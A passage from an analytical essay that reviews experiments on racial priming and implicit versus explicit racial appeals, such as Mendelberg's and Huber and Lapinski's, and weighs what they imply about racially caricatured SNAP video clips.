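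Another difficulty is that resentful people tend to be conservative. A story about welfare might make people's views on the size of government count for more. This would also widen the gap between resentful and unresentful viewers, and *d* would look like evidence of racial priming. Holding conservatism constant doesn't fix the problem, because that accounts only for conservatism's usual influence, not any increase caused by the story. The equation also needs a term for cue × conservatism, so that the two kinds of priming can be estimated separately.

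### The Horton experiment

Mendelberg ran an early test of the theory in spring 1992 with 77 white students at the University of Michigan. All of them had scored in the top or bottom tenth of a large class on the modern racism scale, which is related to the racial resentment scale. Several weeks after taking it, some students watched a 1988 news report about Horton, and the rest watched one about pollution in Boston Harbor that also included criticism of Dukakis. Both groups then answered political questions, which Mendelberg scored from 0 to 1, with 1 the most conservative.

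On an index of five welfare questions, the prejudiced and unprejudiced students differed by 0.10 after the harbour report and by 0.29 after the Horton report. The increase of 0.19 is the priming effect. The Horton report did not widen the gap between the two groups on defence or imports, so it had not made prejudiced students more conservative about everything.

The report was about crime and had this effect without mentioning welfare, which gives some support to the idea that a short clip can bring racial attitudes into a judgement about SNAP. The results for the separate questions are weaker. On welfare spending, the question closest to SNAP's budget, the increase was only 0.06, with a standard error of 0.14. On requiring recipients to work, it was 0.21, but prejudiced students in the harbour group were unexpectedly less supportive of work requirements than unprejudiced ones, and in the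 Horton group the prejudiced students were only as supportive as the unprejudiced ones.

Mendelberg also tested the rival explanation that the Horton story worked by making people think about crime. The story did not increase the influence of concern about crime on views of crime policy, but the test was weak because it relied on a single question, to which 74 percent of participants gave the strongest possible answer. The possibility that the story primed conservatism is harder to dismiss. Conservatism and prejudice had a correlation of 0.72, and the analysis controlled for conservatism but did not test whether the story changed its influence.

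According to Mendelberg, prejudiced students became more opposed to welfare, while unprejudiced students did not change their views. Because only one group moved, the average moved too, unlike in the invented example. On some questions, however, both groups moved. After the Horton report, prejudiced students shifted by 0.17 against spending on programmes for Black Americans, and unprejudiced students shifted by 0.14 in favour. Reminding people of race can evidently evoke sympathy as well as hostility.

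### The welfare-news experiments

For *The Race Card*, Mendelberg moved from crime to welfare and from students to the general public. A random sample of white residents of Ann Arbor and Ypsilanti, Michigan, took part at home in 1993. They watched television news about a political campaign with an anti-welfare message. One version showed Black welfare recipients without mentioning race, another mentioned race explicitly, and a third showed white recipients.

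Racial resentment influenced opinion most after the version of the message that showed Black recipients but did not mention race. The same message with white recipients did not activate racial resentment. These results fit the theory best, but a much larger study later did not reproduce them.

In *Racial Priming Revived*, a 2008 defence of the theory, Mendelberg acknowledges that random assignment to the Michigan experiment's control group failed. The group's members differed from the other 251 participants in several demographic characteristics, so she left them out. Without a control group, the experiment can rank the three versions but can't show how much influence resentment would have had if participants had seen none of them. The silent pictures of Black recipients may have raised that influence above normal, or the other two versions may have pushed it below.

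Mendelberg does report priming relative to a nonracial control group in her other two experiments, the Horton study and one with 228 white residents of New Jersey in 1995. In New Jersey she also gave participants false feedback that placed them either inside or outside the social norm. The norm influenced even people's confidential decisions. This supports her claim that people censor themselves partly to keep a good opinion of themselves, even when nobody is watching. The finding matters for clips that most people watch alone on a phone.

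### One advertisement with different pictures

Nicholas Valentino, Vincent Hutchings and Ismail White (2002) tested more precisely which pictures cause priming. During the 2000 election they made a fictitious 30-second advertisement for George W. Bush, which promised to cut Democrats' spending on "wasteful government programs" and to reform health care. Of the 346 adults who took part, 293 were white. Mendelberg describes five versions, which differed in their pictures:

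- neutral pictures with no racial content
- Black people during the negative lines and white people during the positive ones
- the same pictures of Black people, without the white people
- pictures that made Black people look deserving
- pictures that made white people look undeserving

In a sixth group, which saw no advertisement, racial resentment had no significant effect on whether people preferred Bush. Among people who saw only the pictures of "undeserving" Black people, the effect was 62 points, presumably the gap in support for Bush between the least and most resentful viewers. The advertisement did not increase the effect of nonracial attitudes, so priming of conservatism is a less likely explanation in this case.

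The researchers also tested the premise about memory by timing how quickly participants reacted to words connected with race, such as "black". They assumed that people react faster to words related to something already on their minds. Racial ideas came to mind most easily after the version with only "undeserving" Black people, followed by the version that contrasted Black and white people, and then the one with neutral pictures. The pictures that did most to bring race to mind also did most to increase the influence of resentment, as the theory predicts.

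The 62-point figure is too large to take literally. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 49 white members, and an estimate from so few people can easily be far too high. A follow-up with 314 people in the Detroit area found a similar pattern, which makes the direction of the effect more believable than its size. The outcome was also a vote for president, and a viewer might change their mind about Bush but still want the same amount spent on food stamps.

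The results for the last two sets of pictures are the most relevant to the SNAP clips. Resentment lost its influence when Black people looked deserving, but not when white people looked undeserving. So the harm came from pairing Black people with undeserving behaviour, and pictures that still showed Black people could undo it by countering the stereotype.

The result for "undeserving" white people does not fit Mendelberg's view that replacing Black recipients with white ones makes a message nonracial. This may be because the argument about wasteful spending brings Black recipients to mind whoever is on the screen. The face experiments support this explanation, since many of their participants seem to have pictured a welfare recipient as Black without prompting. If so, an experiment that compared a Black speaker with a white one in otherwise identical SNAP clips could underestimate how much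 race matters, because both clips would prime race to some extent.

### Code words and Black respondents

Most priming research concerns white Americans, and little of it covers food benefits. *When Race Matters and When It Doesn't* (White 2007) reports an experiment on food stamps with 160 Black and 181 white adults in Austin and Baton Rouge in early 2006. Most participants read a news story about Republican plans to cut food stamps and Medicaid. In the story, a Democratic congressman objected that the cuts would hurt certain families, and the description of those families varied at random. A control group read about a broken vase in a museum. Everyone then said whether they wanted more spent on food stamps.

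The table shows the estimated difference in support, measured from 0 to 1, between participants at the bottom and top of an attitude scale. For white participants, the scale measures negative stereotypes of Black people. For Black participants, it measures group identification, the belief that what happens to Black people in general affects their own lives.

| Families in the story | White participants: effect of negative stereotypes | Black participants: effect of group identification |
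|---|---|---|
| None (museum story) | +0.28 | −0.30 |
| African-American | +0.34 | +0.40 |
| Inner-city | −0.54 | −0.27 |
| Poor | −0.13 | +0.15 |
| Working American | +0.08 | −0.01 |

Among white participants, only the coded phrase "inner-city" significantly changed the influence of stereotypes. After reading it, those with the most negative stereotypes were less than half as supportive of food stamp spending as those with the least negative. Openly naming African-American families had no such effect, as the theory predicts.

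This is a stronger test than the Horton experiment in one respect. White's analysis allowed for the story changing the influence of ideology, individualism and several other attitudes at the same time, and racial stereotypes still stood out. The test is weaker in other respects, because each group had fewer than 40 white members and participants answered the questions about racial attitudes after reading the story, which could have affected their answers.

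The explicit version was also sympathetic to Black families, with a congressman defending them. It shows that mentioning race need not prime white readers' stereotypes, but it can't show how those readers would react to open contempt, such as a SNAP clip captioned with an insult about Black women.

Code words can even bring race into a subject that has little to do with it. In an experiment just before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, White had some participants read about a congressman who opposed the war because the country should be fighting poverty and layoffs instead. Among white readers, those who felt colder towards Black people became much more likely to support the war. This did not happen when the congressman instead mentioned the risk to Black and Hispanic soldiers. Only 24 white participants read the version about poverty and layoffs, so the result is suggestive at best.

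Black participants responded almost the opposite way. In the food stamp experiment, naming African-American families made group identification a strong predictor of support for more spending. The word "poor" had a smaller effect in the same direction, and "inner-city" had none. Black people have no reason to suppress a wish to help their own group, so an explicit appeal does not cause the conflict that Mendelberg describes in white people.

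White argues that "inner-city" failed because it made people think of crime, and with it a part of the Black community that some Black people do not want to defend. Among Black participants who read the phrase, 37 percent named crime as one of the country's three most important problems, compared with 19 percent of the control group. Those who identified strongly with Black people and worried about crime were the least supportive of food stamps. Splitting a group of 30 people this way leaves very few in each part, so White's explanation is only plausible.

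If this is right, though, the SNAP clips could also reduce support among some Black viewers, who might want to distance themselves from a woman who sells her benefits or boasts about her children's several fathers. This effect would work mainly through judgements about who deserves help, and would not require viewers to resent Black people. An analysis of only white viewers would miss it.

### What happens in the brain

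Most evidence that people censor themselves comes from their answers. Gonzalez and Haas (2024) looked for signs of self-censorship in brain activity in *The neural mechanisms of race priming in American politics*. They scanned the brains of 27 white adults while each made 160 decisions about whether to support giving money to an applicant. The only information about each applicant was an irrelevant detail, such as a habit of humming while eating.

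Before each description, the researchers showed a Black or white man's face. In half the blocks of decisions, the face stayed on screen for a full second, and participants knew it was the applicant's. In the other half, it appeared for 30 milliseconds between patterns of black and white dots, usually too briefly for anyone to notice it consciously. According to the theory, participants should show bias against Black applicants when the face is hidden and less bias when it is visible, with a different pattern of brain activity in each case.

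The visible faces produced more activity, roughly as expected, in regions that scientists associate with detecting conflict and controlling responses, including the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the prefrontal cortex. Participants also slightly favoured Black applicants when they could see the faces, and those whose preference shifted most in that direction showed more activity in the regions linked to conflict and emotion.

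When the faces were hidden, participants showed no bias against Black applicants, and the amygdala, which responds to emotionally significant things, was no more active than when the faces were visible. This half of the theory matters more for the SNAP clips because it explains how a cue could do harm without anyone noticing.

The failure is not conclusive. Eleven participants said they could make out the race of the supposedly hidden faces. Nobody knew that the faces belonged to applicants, so there was little reason for the faces to affect a decision. Supporting a stranger who hums is also very different from judging a welfare programme.

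But the successful half is weaker than it looks, because Gonzalez and Haas compared visible faces with hidden ones, not Black faces with white ones. The extra brain activity could come from seeing a person and connecting them with a request for money, which takes more thought than looking at dots. The scans fit self-censorship about race, but they would probably look similar if participants were only paying more attention.

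### Are the SNAP clips implicit appeals?

The theory's predictions for the SNAP clips depend on how viewers interpret them. Mendelberg classifies an appeal by its content, not by its maker's intentions or its effect on the audience. An appeal is explicit if it uses words such as "blacks" or "race" to disparage Black people or defend white people's privileges, and implicit if it conveys the same message through pictures or coded words.

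By this rule, most of the clips are implicit. They show a Black woman and often give her an exaggerated way of speaking, but they seldom name a racial group. Even the July clip, with six children and a watermelon, an old prop of racist caricature, would count as implicit if nobody in it mentions race. Mendelberg admits in a footnote that the scheme is imperfect because it counts even a highly stereotypical picture as implicit.

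According to the theory, implicit appeals work because their racial content seems incidental. In the July clip, that content is almost the whole point. Many viewers noticed it, and both HuffPost and Axios called the videos racist in their headlines. A clip can therefore meet the definition of an implicit appeal but lack the quality that is supposed to make such appeals work.

Viewers censor themselves only if they notice that the message disparages Black people. Noticing that the woman is Black is not enough, since Black people were in plain view in the version of the Bush advertisement that primed resentment most strongly. A clip about fraud gives viewers another explanation for their anger. Someone watching a woman boast about selling her benefits can tell themselves that they would be just as angry at anybody who did it. That is harder with the July clip, because the woman breaks no rule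 and most of the detail is caricature. If the theory is right, clips about fraud should therefore prime resentment more effectively than clips that merely mock.

Where people see a clip could matter as much as what is in it. Mendelberg argues that journalists can turn an implicit appeal into an explicit one by describing it in racial words or by pointing out that it breaks the norm of equality. Someone who first saw a clip in the HuffPost article would have had that warning, but someone who came across it on TikTok might have had none, and might have found hundreds of people enjoying it in the comments. People censor themselves partly because they fear disapproval, so approving comments could weaken that restraint even in a viewer who knows that the clip is racist.

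Researchers could test this fairly easily by randomly adding a caption that calls the clip racist. If the theory is right, racial resentment should influence views on SNAP less among people who see the caption. But this assumes that Americans still reject openly racist messages, and some evidence suggests they no longer reliably do. In *Trumping the Equality Norm*, Anspach (2021) randomly showed people one of three tweets by Donald Trump. One was about the economy, one was about crime in inner cities, and one falsely claimed that Black people were responsible for 81 percent of white homicide victims. Both racial tweets, including the one that named Black people outright, had effects that varied with people's racial resentment.

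## Why racial priming experiments disagree

Mendelberg's theory was in dispute long before Anspach tested Trump's tweets. The biggest challenge came from two political scientists, Gregory Huber and John Lapinski. *The “Race Card” Revisited* (2006) reports their two randomised experiments, in which over 6,300 people from a national sample took part online at home. Their test advertisements resembled the SNAP clips much more closely than a news report about Willie Horton does.

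In one experiment, participants saw one of three advertisements. Two attacked welfare and pictured a Black woman receiving it, and one of these added that too many recipients, "especially blacks", take advantage of taxpayers. The third was about something else and had no racial content. In the other experiment, everyone saw an attack on welfare that pictured either a Black woman or a white woman, with or without the words about Black people. Participants in both experiments then gave their views on policies connected with race.

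Participants disliked the explicit appeals, as Mendelberg would expect. But the implicit appeals did not increase the influence of racial resentment any more than the explicit ones did, and neither had a statistically significant priming effect in the main analysis.

Huber and Lapinski's explanation is that Mendelberg's theory combines reactions that occur in different people. An implicit appeal has an advantage only if the same viewer is open to priming and rejects explicit messages. They argue that less educated people are open to priming but don't reject explicit appeals, while better educated people reject explicit appeals but also resist priming. The sociology website The Society Pages quotes them as writing that, for less educated voters, explicit appeals "do not generate the egalitarian counter-reaction that inhibits racial priming". They could be right, but Mendelberg points out that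 the priming effect was not statistically significant among less educated participants either.

### Mendelberg's reply

Mendelberg replied in 2008 that 17 experiments with over 5,000 participants had found effects of racial cues, so a study that found none needed explaining. In one of those experiments, which also used a national sample, Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley asked 290 white adults by telephone whether to spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on antipoverty programmes. Respondents' racial attitudes influenced their answers only when the question called the criminals "inner-city".

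The 17 studies on the list are weaker evidence than their number suggests. One compared people interviewed at different times during the 1988 campaign, so it wasn't an experiment. Many of the others were about crime, and only White's was about food stamps. Most compared a racial cue with a nonracial one and never tested an explicit message, so they can't show that implicit messages work better than explicit ones. Small experiments that found no effect may also have gone unpublished.

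Mendelberg's most damaging criticism of the 2006 experiments is that many participants may never have seen their advertisement. Huber and Lapinski referred readers to an earlier study by Lapinski and Joshua Clinton for details of the procedure, and in that study technical problems stopped 62 percent of participants from receiving any advertisement in the first wave.

If the same thing happened in 2006, only 38 percent of participants saw what they were supposed to see, and any effect would appear at 38 percent of its true size. The experiments would then provide about as much information as one with 900 people who had all watched (6,300 × 0.38²). That is still more people than in most of the 17 studies, but it is much weaker evidence than 6,300 would provide, especially since the researchers divided participants among seven groups.

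But nobody has shown that the failure rate was the same. The company that ran the panel later told Mendelberg that recent non-academic studies had a success rate of 75 to 78 percent. Huber and Lapinski also found that participants reacted similarly to the explicit soundtrack whether the picture showed a Black woman or a white woman, which suggests that at least some of them heard it.

Mendelberg also argued that the explicit and implicit messages seemed too alike. When Huber and Lapinski asked whether it was good for democracy that groups ran such advertisements, disapproval was only 6 or 7 percentage points higher for the explicit version than for the implicit one. But as Mendelberg says, the question was vague, so this small difference is poor evidence that people could not tell the messages apart. The difference could also be small because some people did not see the advertisements. If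 only 38 percent saw them, a 7-point difference overall would mean a difference of about 18 points among those who did.

The pictures were probably not the problem. According to Mendelberg, the same images increased opposition to welfare spending by 5 points in an experiment by Frank Gilliam. However, that was a change in average opinion, which does not show that racial attitudes became more influential.

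In *Testing the Implicit-Explicit Model of Racialized Political Communication* (2008), Huber and Lapinski called these concerns unfounded and argued that the studies supporting Mendelberg had serious flaws. In her last reply, *Racial Priming* (2008), Mendelberg wrote that the two sides agreed more than their exchange suggested, since both accepted that racial attitudes shape views on policy and that implicit messages can prime those attitudes. They still disagreed about explicit messages, and that disagreement matters most for clips as blatant as some of the SNAP videos.

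### Asking about race before the advertisement

Mendelberg also objects to the timing of the questions about racial attitudes, which Huber and Lapinski asked just before showing the advertisements. If those questions got everyone thinking about race, they would already have increased the influence of racial resentment in every group, including the one that saw no racial message, and the advertisements could have added little.

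Measuring racial resentment after viewers have seen a story is also risky. According to Mendelberg, crime stories in a large experiment by Gilliam and Shanto Iyengar increased viewers' racial resentment. A researcher who sorted those viewers by their resentment after the story would no longer be comparing similar people across groups, even though the experiment assigned the stories at random.

Albertson and Jessee (2022), in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, tested whether question order matters by repeating the experiment that compares "welfare" with "assistance to the poor". They randomly asked 1,590 online participants the racial resentment questions either before or after it. On a scale from −1 (too little spending) to 1 (too much), the word "welfare" moved answers by 0.27 towards "too much". The effect was about 15 percent smaller when the resentment questions came afterwards,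 a difference that could easily be due to chance. If asking about race first had weakened the effect, it should have been smaller when those questions came first.

The word "welfare" also had a stronger effect on more resentful participants, as expected from racial priming, though the two phrases may bring different programmes to mind. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect of question order, particularly on the priming effect.

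In the most recent test, *Measuring racial attitudes pre-treatment in survey experiments*, Christiani, Kelly and Morgan (2026) also varied the kind of question. Before the experiment, they asked some participants about stereotypes, gave others one of two versions of the racial resentment scale, and asked the rest nothing about race. They did not find widespread bias from asking first, but they did find it when the questions asked people whether they endorsed stereotypes, which is a blunter way of raising the subject.

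The evidence on this objection favours Huber and Lapinski, though not entirely. They were studying racial resentment, and that scale caused no general problem. But when Sheagley and Clifford compared asking questions immediately before an experiment with asking them in an earlier survey, the timing mattered only for racial resentment, so asking weeks in advance is still the safest approach. The better reason to doubt Huber and Lapinski's result is now that their participants may not have seen the advertisements, and none of this work shows whether they did.

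### Have the norms changed?

Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek (2018), in *The changing norms of racial political rhetoric*, accept that implicit racial appeals may once have worked better than explicit ones, but argue that they no longer do because Americans have stopped rejecting explicit appeals. They base this on four nationally representative survey experiments. One used news stories, based on real reports from Hartford, Connecticut, that either contrasted the city with its suburbs or explicitly mentioned Black and white people. Another used criticism of social welfare legislation that referred either to "the poor" or to "Blacks".

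Racial attitudes influenced opinion strongly, and about equally, after both kinds of message. Many participants recognised the hostile racial content, but it did not anger or disturb them. This is a more serious problem for Mendelberg's theory than people failing to notice the content, because pointing out that a message is racist can't do much good if the audience already knows and doesn't mind.

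Implicit and explicit messages could have equal results because both increase the influence of racial attitudes, or because that influence was already high and neither message added to it. Equal results are therefore not evidence that racial cues have no effect. Telling the two explanations apart requires a control group that sees no racial cue.

The timing is a problem for the changed-norms account. Weaker norms cannot explain Huber and Lapinski's result, because their participants did object to explicit appeals and implicit ones still had no advantage. Trump is not a sufficient explanation either. Reny, Valenzuela and Collingwood ran one experiment before his rise and another after his 2016 victory, and they report in *No, You're Playing the Race Card* (2019) that Mendelberg's distinction "always fails for anti-Black appeals". Gonzalez and Haas cite the same research as evidence that priming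 still depends on context, but the context that matters for the SNAP clips is hostility towards Black people.

Campaigns have become more openly racial. Valentino, Newburg and Neuner analysed presidential campaigns from 1984 onwards and found more racial rhetoric in 2016. This fits the idea that the norm against such rhetoric has weakened, but doesn't prove it, because politicians can say things that much of the public still dislikes.

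Anspach's experiment also fits, although the outcomes it measured were not closely related to welfare policy. Both the coded and the openly racist tweets made resentful participants more likely to describe Black people in harsh, stereotypical language. Neither changed which issues participants thought were most important. Valenzuela and Reny (2021), in *Evolution of Experiments on Racial Priming*, still treat it as an open question whether implicit messages prime white Americans' racial attitudes at all.

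### Lower support without priming

A racial cue can reduce support for a policy without strengthening the influence of racial attitudes on that support. This seems to have happened in six experiments on education spending, in which researchers randomly varied a few words describing who would benefit. All the participants were non-Hispanic white Americans. The experiments were part of the 1990 General Social Survey, a 2004 panel of the American National Election Studies and a 2021 online survey.

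| Year and programme | In favour, nonracial wording | In favour, racial or coded wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, schools and early education | 87% (poor neighbourhoods) | 68% (Black neighbourhoods) |
| 1990, college scholarships | 92% (disadvantaged children) | 69% (Black children) |
| 2004, early education | 69% (poor children) | 52% (Black children) |
| 2004, schools | 67% (public schools) | 48% (big city schools) |
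| 2021, schools | 70% (public schools) | 54% (Black schools), 63% (urban schools) |
| 2021, pre-kindergarten | 79% (poor children) | 72% (poor Black children), 72% (poor inner-city children) |

Support was lower with the racial or coded wording every time. According to Mendelberg's theory, the coded words should have widened the gap between more and less prejudiced people, but neither the coded nor the explicit words did so significantly in any of the experiments. The 1990 and 2004 results also suggest that priming could fail well before Barack Obama's presidency, which is further evidence against the idea that it stopped working only recently.

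The analysis of the six experiments attributes the lower support to people favouring their own group. Most white respondents can imagine white children among "poor children" or in "public schools", and they may prefer to fund programmes that include people like themselves, even if they feel no hostility towards Black children.

That is plausible, but these experiments are not strong evidence for it. People can infer from "poor neighbourhoods" that the money will go where it is needed, but they can't infer that from "Black neighbourhoods". Some people also object on principle to programmes for one racial group. In the 2021 pre-kindergarten experiment, where every version described the children as poor, the gap was only 7 points, and the effect of naming Black children was not statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that most of the earlier comparisons mentioned poverty in only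 one version. They also found no evidence in 2004 that people with warmer feelings towards white people reacted more strongly, although they argue that favouritism doesn't depend on such feelings.

The results also do not rule out a role for prejudice. The 1990 analysis used stereotypes about intelligence and violence, not the stereotype about work that matters most for welfare. Each experiment had about 700 to 1,125 participants, which is not many for detecting a difference in how two kinds of people react.

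The researchers suggest that priming may have failed because people's regard for education and sympathy for children offset the negative associations of the racial cue. They think this might also explain some earlier failures, including Huber and Lapinski's. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is true, the education results are a poor guide to the SNAP clips, because a clip of an adult boasting about fraud gives viewers little reason for sympathy.

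### Saturation

If people already closely associate an issue with race, one more message may have little effect, which researchers sometimes call saturation. In Gilliam and Iyengar's crime-news experiment, nearly half of the people who saw a story with no picture of a suspect later remembered seeing a Black suspect. They reacted much like people who had seen one. Showing a Black suspect added little because many viewers had already imagined one.

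A test from the 2012 presidential election shows how saturation might work in politics. The Republican candidate, Mitt Romney, ran an advertisement that made the questionable claim that President Obama had ended work requirements for welfare. YouGov showed it to a random half of 1,000 respondents, then asked how much each candidate's policies would help or hurt various groups. The political scientist Michael Tesler reported the results on The Society Pages.

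The advertisement did not noticeably change people's average answers. Racial resentment predicted whether people who had seen it thought Romney would help the poor, the middle class and Black Americans, but had almost no relationship with views of his policies among people who had not. The advertisement did not increase the influence of party or ideology. YouGov had measured resentment eight months earlier, so the argument over question order does not apply to this test.

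Opinions about Obama's policies did not become any more racial, even though the advertisement attacked him. Tesler's explanation is that racial attitudes were already so strongly linked to Obama that one advertisement could not add much. This is reasonable, but Tesler offered it after seeing the results. The survey asked about five groups for each candidate, and the advertisement primed resentment on only three of the ten questions. Respondents answered the questions about voting and candidate favourability before seeing the advertisement, so the test can't show whether it affected either.

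Ali, Beramendi and colleagues (2026), in *Race, redistribution, and partisanship*, describe saturation more precisely. They assume that voters can see the same policy as help for everyone or as a transfer to minorities, and that a racial cue pushes them towards the second view. In simplified form:

effect of the cue = *k* × (1 − *r*) × *g*

Here *r* is how far someone already sees the policy in racial terms, from 0 to 1, and *g* is how much their support would change if their view went from completely race-neutral to completely racial. The term *k*, also from 0 to 1, is how much they learn from the cue, and it is higher when they are unsure what to think.

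Suppose *g* is −20 points. For an unfamiliar policy, *r* might be 0.1 and *k* 0.5, so the cue lowers support by 9 points. For a policy that people have argued about for decades, *r* might be 0.9 and *k* 0.1, so the same cue lowers support by only 0.2 points. The person with an *r* of 0.9 is no less influenced by race, because they had already taken it into account before seeing the cue.

Ali and colleagues based this model on experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2020 they surveyed 2,700 people in six states. Some read that the disease disproportionately affected Black and Hispanic communities, while a control group read that its impact differed from place to place. The racial message reduced support for a tax on great wealth by 4.7 percentage points and for higher taxes on high incomes by 3.8 points. Support for each tax fell about 8 points more among Republicans than among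 other respondents.

In March 2021, after Joe Biden became president, the researchers used a stronger message with figures showing that Black people in some states had suffered more than white people. It again reduced overall support for the two taxes, by 5.0 and 5.8 points, but this time it did not change Republicans' views. Republican support for the wealth tax had already fallen by more than 10 points in the control group since October, so Republicans seem to have reached their party's position without the racial message.

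The pattern fits the model, as expected, because the researchers developed the model to explain it. Several results, including the differences between Republicans and others, were statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, which is looser than the usual 5 percent. The experiments also compared people by political party rather than by racial attitudes, so they show that racial framing can lose its effect on a group, but they do not directly test racial priming.

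### What a crude clip might do

The July 2025 clip, with its six children and watermelon, is a useful case because its racial content is obvious. The table uses invented numbers to show how the explanations differ. Each number is the gap in support for SNAP, in points out of 100, between the least and most resentful white viewers.

| Explanation | After an unrelated video | After a subtle clip | After a crude clip |
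|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers reject open racism (Mendelberg) | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Viewers no longer reject it (Valentino and colleagues) | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| SNAP is already saturated with race | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Viewers favour their own group | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Of the four theories, only Mendelberg's gives much reason to worry less about crude clips, and the evidence since 2006 makes it hard to rely on, at least for messages about Black people. If Valentino and colleagues are right, a crude clip would prime resentment just as well as a subtle one. If Huber and Lapinski are right, both kinds of clip would prime less educated viewers but not better educated ones.

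Favouring one's own group would not widen the gap, but it could lower average support among white viewers if a clip led them to think of SNAP as a programme for Black people. The effect might well be smaller than in the education experiments, because those questions changed which children would receive the money, whereas a clip does not change SNAP's rules.

Saturation is a strong possibility for SNAP because the "welfare queen" stereotype is so old. If so, the clips would have changed opinion least among the people who seemed most excited by them, since those viewers would already have seen food stamps in racial terms. The clips could have had more effect on people without a settled view of the programme. They might also have had more effect on opinion about a newer question, such as whether the government should have used contingency money to pay benefits during the shutdown.

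Only Mendelberg's row has different numbers for subtle and crude clips. An experiment that compared only those two types of clip could therefore count against her theory, but researchers would also need the unrelated video to find out which of the other explanations was right.

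## How recipients' perceived race changes support for welfare

The closest precedent for the SNAP clips is a television experiment about an invented welfare recipient called Rhonda Germaine, which the political scientist Franklin Gilliam published in 1999. Mendelberg cited its finding that pictures of a Black woman increased opposition to welfare spending by 5 points. Gilliam's own account in Nieman Reports, *The 'Welfare Queen' Experiment*, includes that finding and several in the opposite direction.

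Gilliam recruited people at a shopping mall in Los Angeles and paid them $15 each. In the story he created, Rhonda worries that new welfare laws will make it harder to look after her children. He placed it in the middle of an 11-minute newscast, complete with commercials, and told viewers that it came from a recent news programme. Participants were randomly divided between four conditions:

- the story with a photograph of Rhonda as a Black woman
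- the story with a photograph of Rhonda as a white woman
- the story with no photograph
- no story about welfare

Each photograph appeared twice, for about five seconds each time. Afterwards, participants answered questions about welfare, race and the roles of women. The table gives the results for white viewers.

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Black Rhonda compared with white Rhonda | Opposition to welfare spending 5 percent higher, blame on individuals 10 percent higher |
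| White Rhonda compared with Black Rhonda | Negative views of Black people 12 percent higher |
| White Rhonda compared with no photograph | Negative views of Black people 23 percent higher |
| Either photograph compared with no photograph | Opposition to welfare spending lower |
| Any welfare story compared with none | Support for traditional women's roles 12 percent higher, no effect on views of welfare or race |

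The 5 percent figure is the difference between the people who saw each of the two photographs. Seeing a woman of either race lowered opposition to welfare spending, so the Black Rhonda may only have won less sympathy than the white Rhonda, without turning anyone against welfare.

The welfare stories had no effect on views of welfare in the last row's comparison, which comes closest to testing whether a clip turns people against SNAP. That comparison combines all three versions of the story, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. Still, Gilliam's conclusion that the full "welfare queen" story leads viewers to oppose welfare spending depends on comparing one photograph with the other.

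The numbers are also uncertain. Gilliam's article gives few sample sizes, but 136 people took its test of what viewers remembered. If the same 136 people were split evenly between the two photographs, the difference between two percentages could have a standard error of almost 9 points, so a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Gilliam did not expect the white Rhonda to produce the most hostility towards Black people. He speculates that white viewers hold white mothers in higher regard. In the memory test, nearly 80 percent of white participants correctly remembered the Black Rhonda's race, but fewer than half remembered the white Rhonda's. Some viewers may therefore have thought of Black recipients whoever was on the screen, as the Bush advertisement with "undeserving" white people also suggested. That could explain why changing the photograph did not remove the hostility,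 but not why it increased it.

Rhonda also differs from the women in the SNAP clips, who shout, boast and steal. She is a worried mother whom viewers see for ten seconds in total. Her story may have lowered opposition because seeing her face made it more moving. A clip that gives viewers a reason to despise the speaker could easily increase opposition.

### A photograph beside a mortgage question

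A later experiment found that the same photograph could shift the opinions of white supporters and white opponents of Donald Trump in opposite directions. Luttig, Federico and Lavine (2017), in *Supporters and opponents of Donald Trump respond differently to racial cues*, asked people about government help for homeowners struggling with their mortgages. A picture of a man beside a foreclosure sign stayed on the screen while they answered. The man was Black for some respondents and white for others, and the picture was otherwise identical.

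Good Authority's *We showed Trump voters photos of black and white Americans*, the researchers' own summary, reports results for the 746 white respondents. Among Trump supporters, 59 percent of those who saw the Black man opposed the programme, compared with 51 percent of those who saw the white man. Among other white respondents, opposition was lower for those who saw the Black man (22 percent) than for those who saw the white man (28 percent). Anger at the programme and blame for the homeowners followed the same pattern.

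The photograph therefore widened the gap between the two political groups by 14 points, from 23 to 37.

The researchers got similar results after controlling for party, ideology, income and other characteristics. According to Quartz's *A new study shows Trump fans can be easily coaxed into being more racist*, responses to the photograph did not depend on how people felt about Hillary Clinton, so strong feelings about any candidate could not alone explain the results.

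This result is fragile. If the four groups were about the same size, neither the 8-point nor the 6-point difference is large enough to rule out chance, and the 14-point contrast is barely large enough. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The experiment also had no version without a photograph, so it can't show whether the photograph of the Black man increased opposition among Trump supporters or the photograph of the white man reduced it.

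### Changing the number people have in mind

A photograph shows one recipient, and viewers infer for themselves what the others are like. In *Race and Redistribution in the United States*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether white Americans support welfare less when they think more of its recipients are Black.

To test whether beliefs about recipients' race change support for welfare, the researchers showed participants different but true figures from a Census Bureau survey. They could do this because the racial make-up of welfare recipients in the survey varies by chance between small groups, such as people born in different months. This method avoided deceiving participants with false figures. It also avoided comparing people who already held different beliefs, since those people differ in other ways too.

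They ran two online experiments in 2021, with 9,775 participants in total. "Welfare" meant cash assistance for poor families, Medicaid, SNAP, housing assistance and Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for older and disabled people with little money. The procedure had five main steps:

1. Participants guessed what share of adult recipients were Black, with a chance to win $100 if they were within 2 percentage points of the truth.
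2. The researchers randomly showed them a low figure, a high figure or no figure. Those who saw one also learned which birth months it covered and that it might not represent everyone.
3. Participants who had seen a figure took a quick test on it, saw it again and made a new guess about all recipients.
4. Everyone entered another lottery for $100 and could promise any winnings to one of two think tanks. One works on behalf of people with low incomes, and many of the other's proposals would reduce welfare spending.
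5. The researchers asked whether recipients were poor through no fault of their own and whether welfare lifts people out of poverty.

In experiment 2, some members of the group that saw no figure made their guess only after the donation question.

Before seeing any figures, white participants guessed on average that 38 percent of recipients were Black, and Black participants guessed 35 percent. The true share was about 21 percent, and 86 percent of all participants overestimated it. One likely reason is that participants thought Black people made up 27 percent of the US population, about twice the real share.

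The main analysis covers white participants who saw a figure. It uses the random choice between the high and low figures as what economists call an instrument, meaning something that changes a belief without being connected to anything else about the person. The calculation is a division:

effect of one point of belief = difference in donations between the groups ÷ difference in believed Black share between the groups

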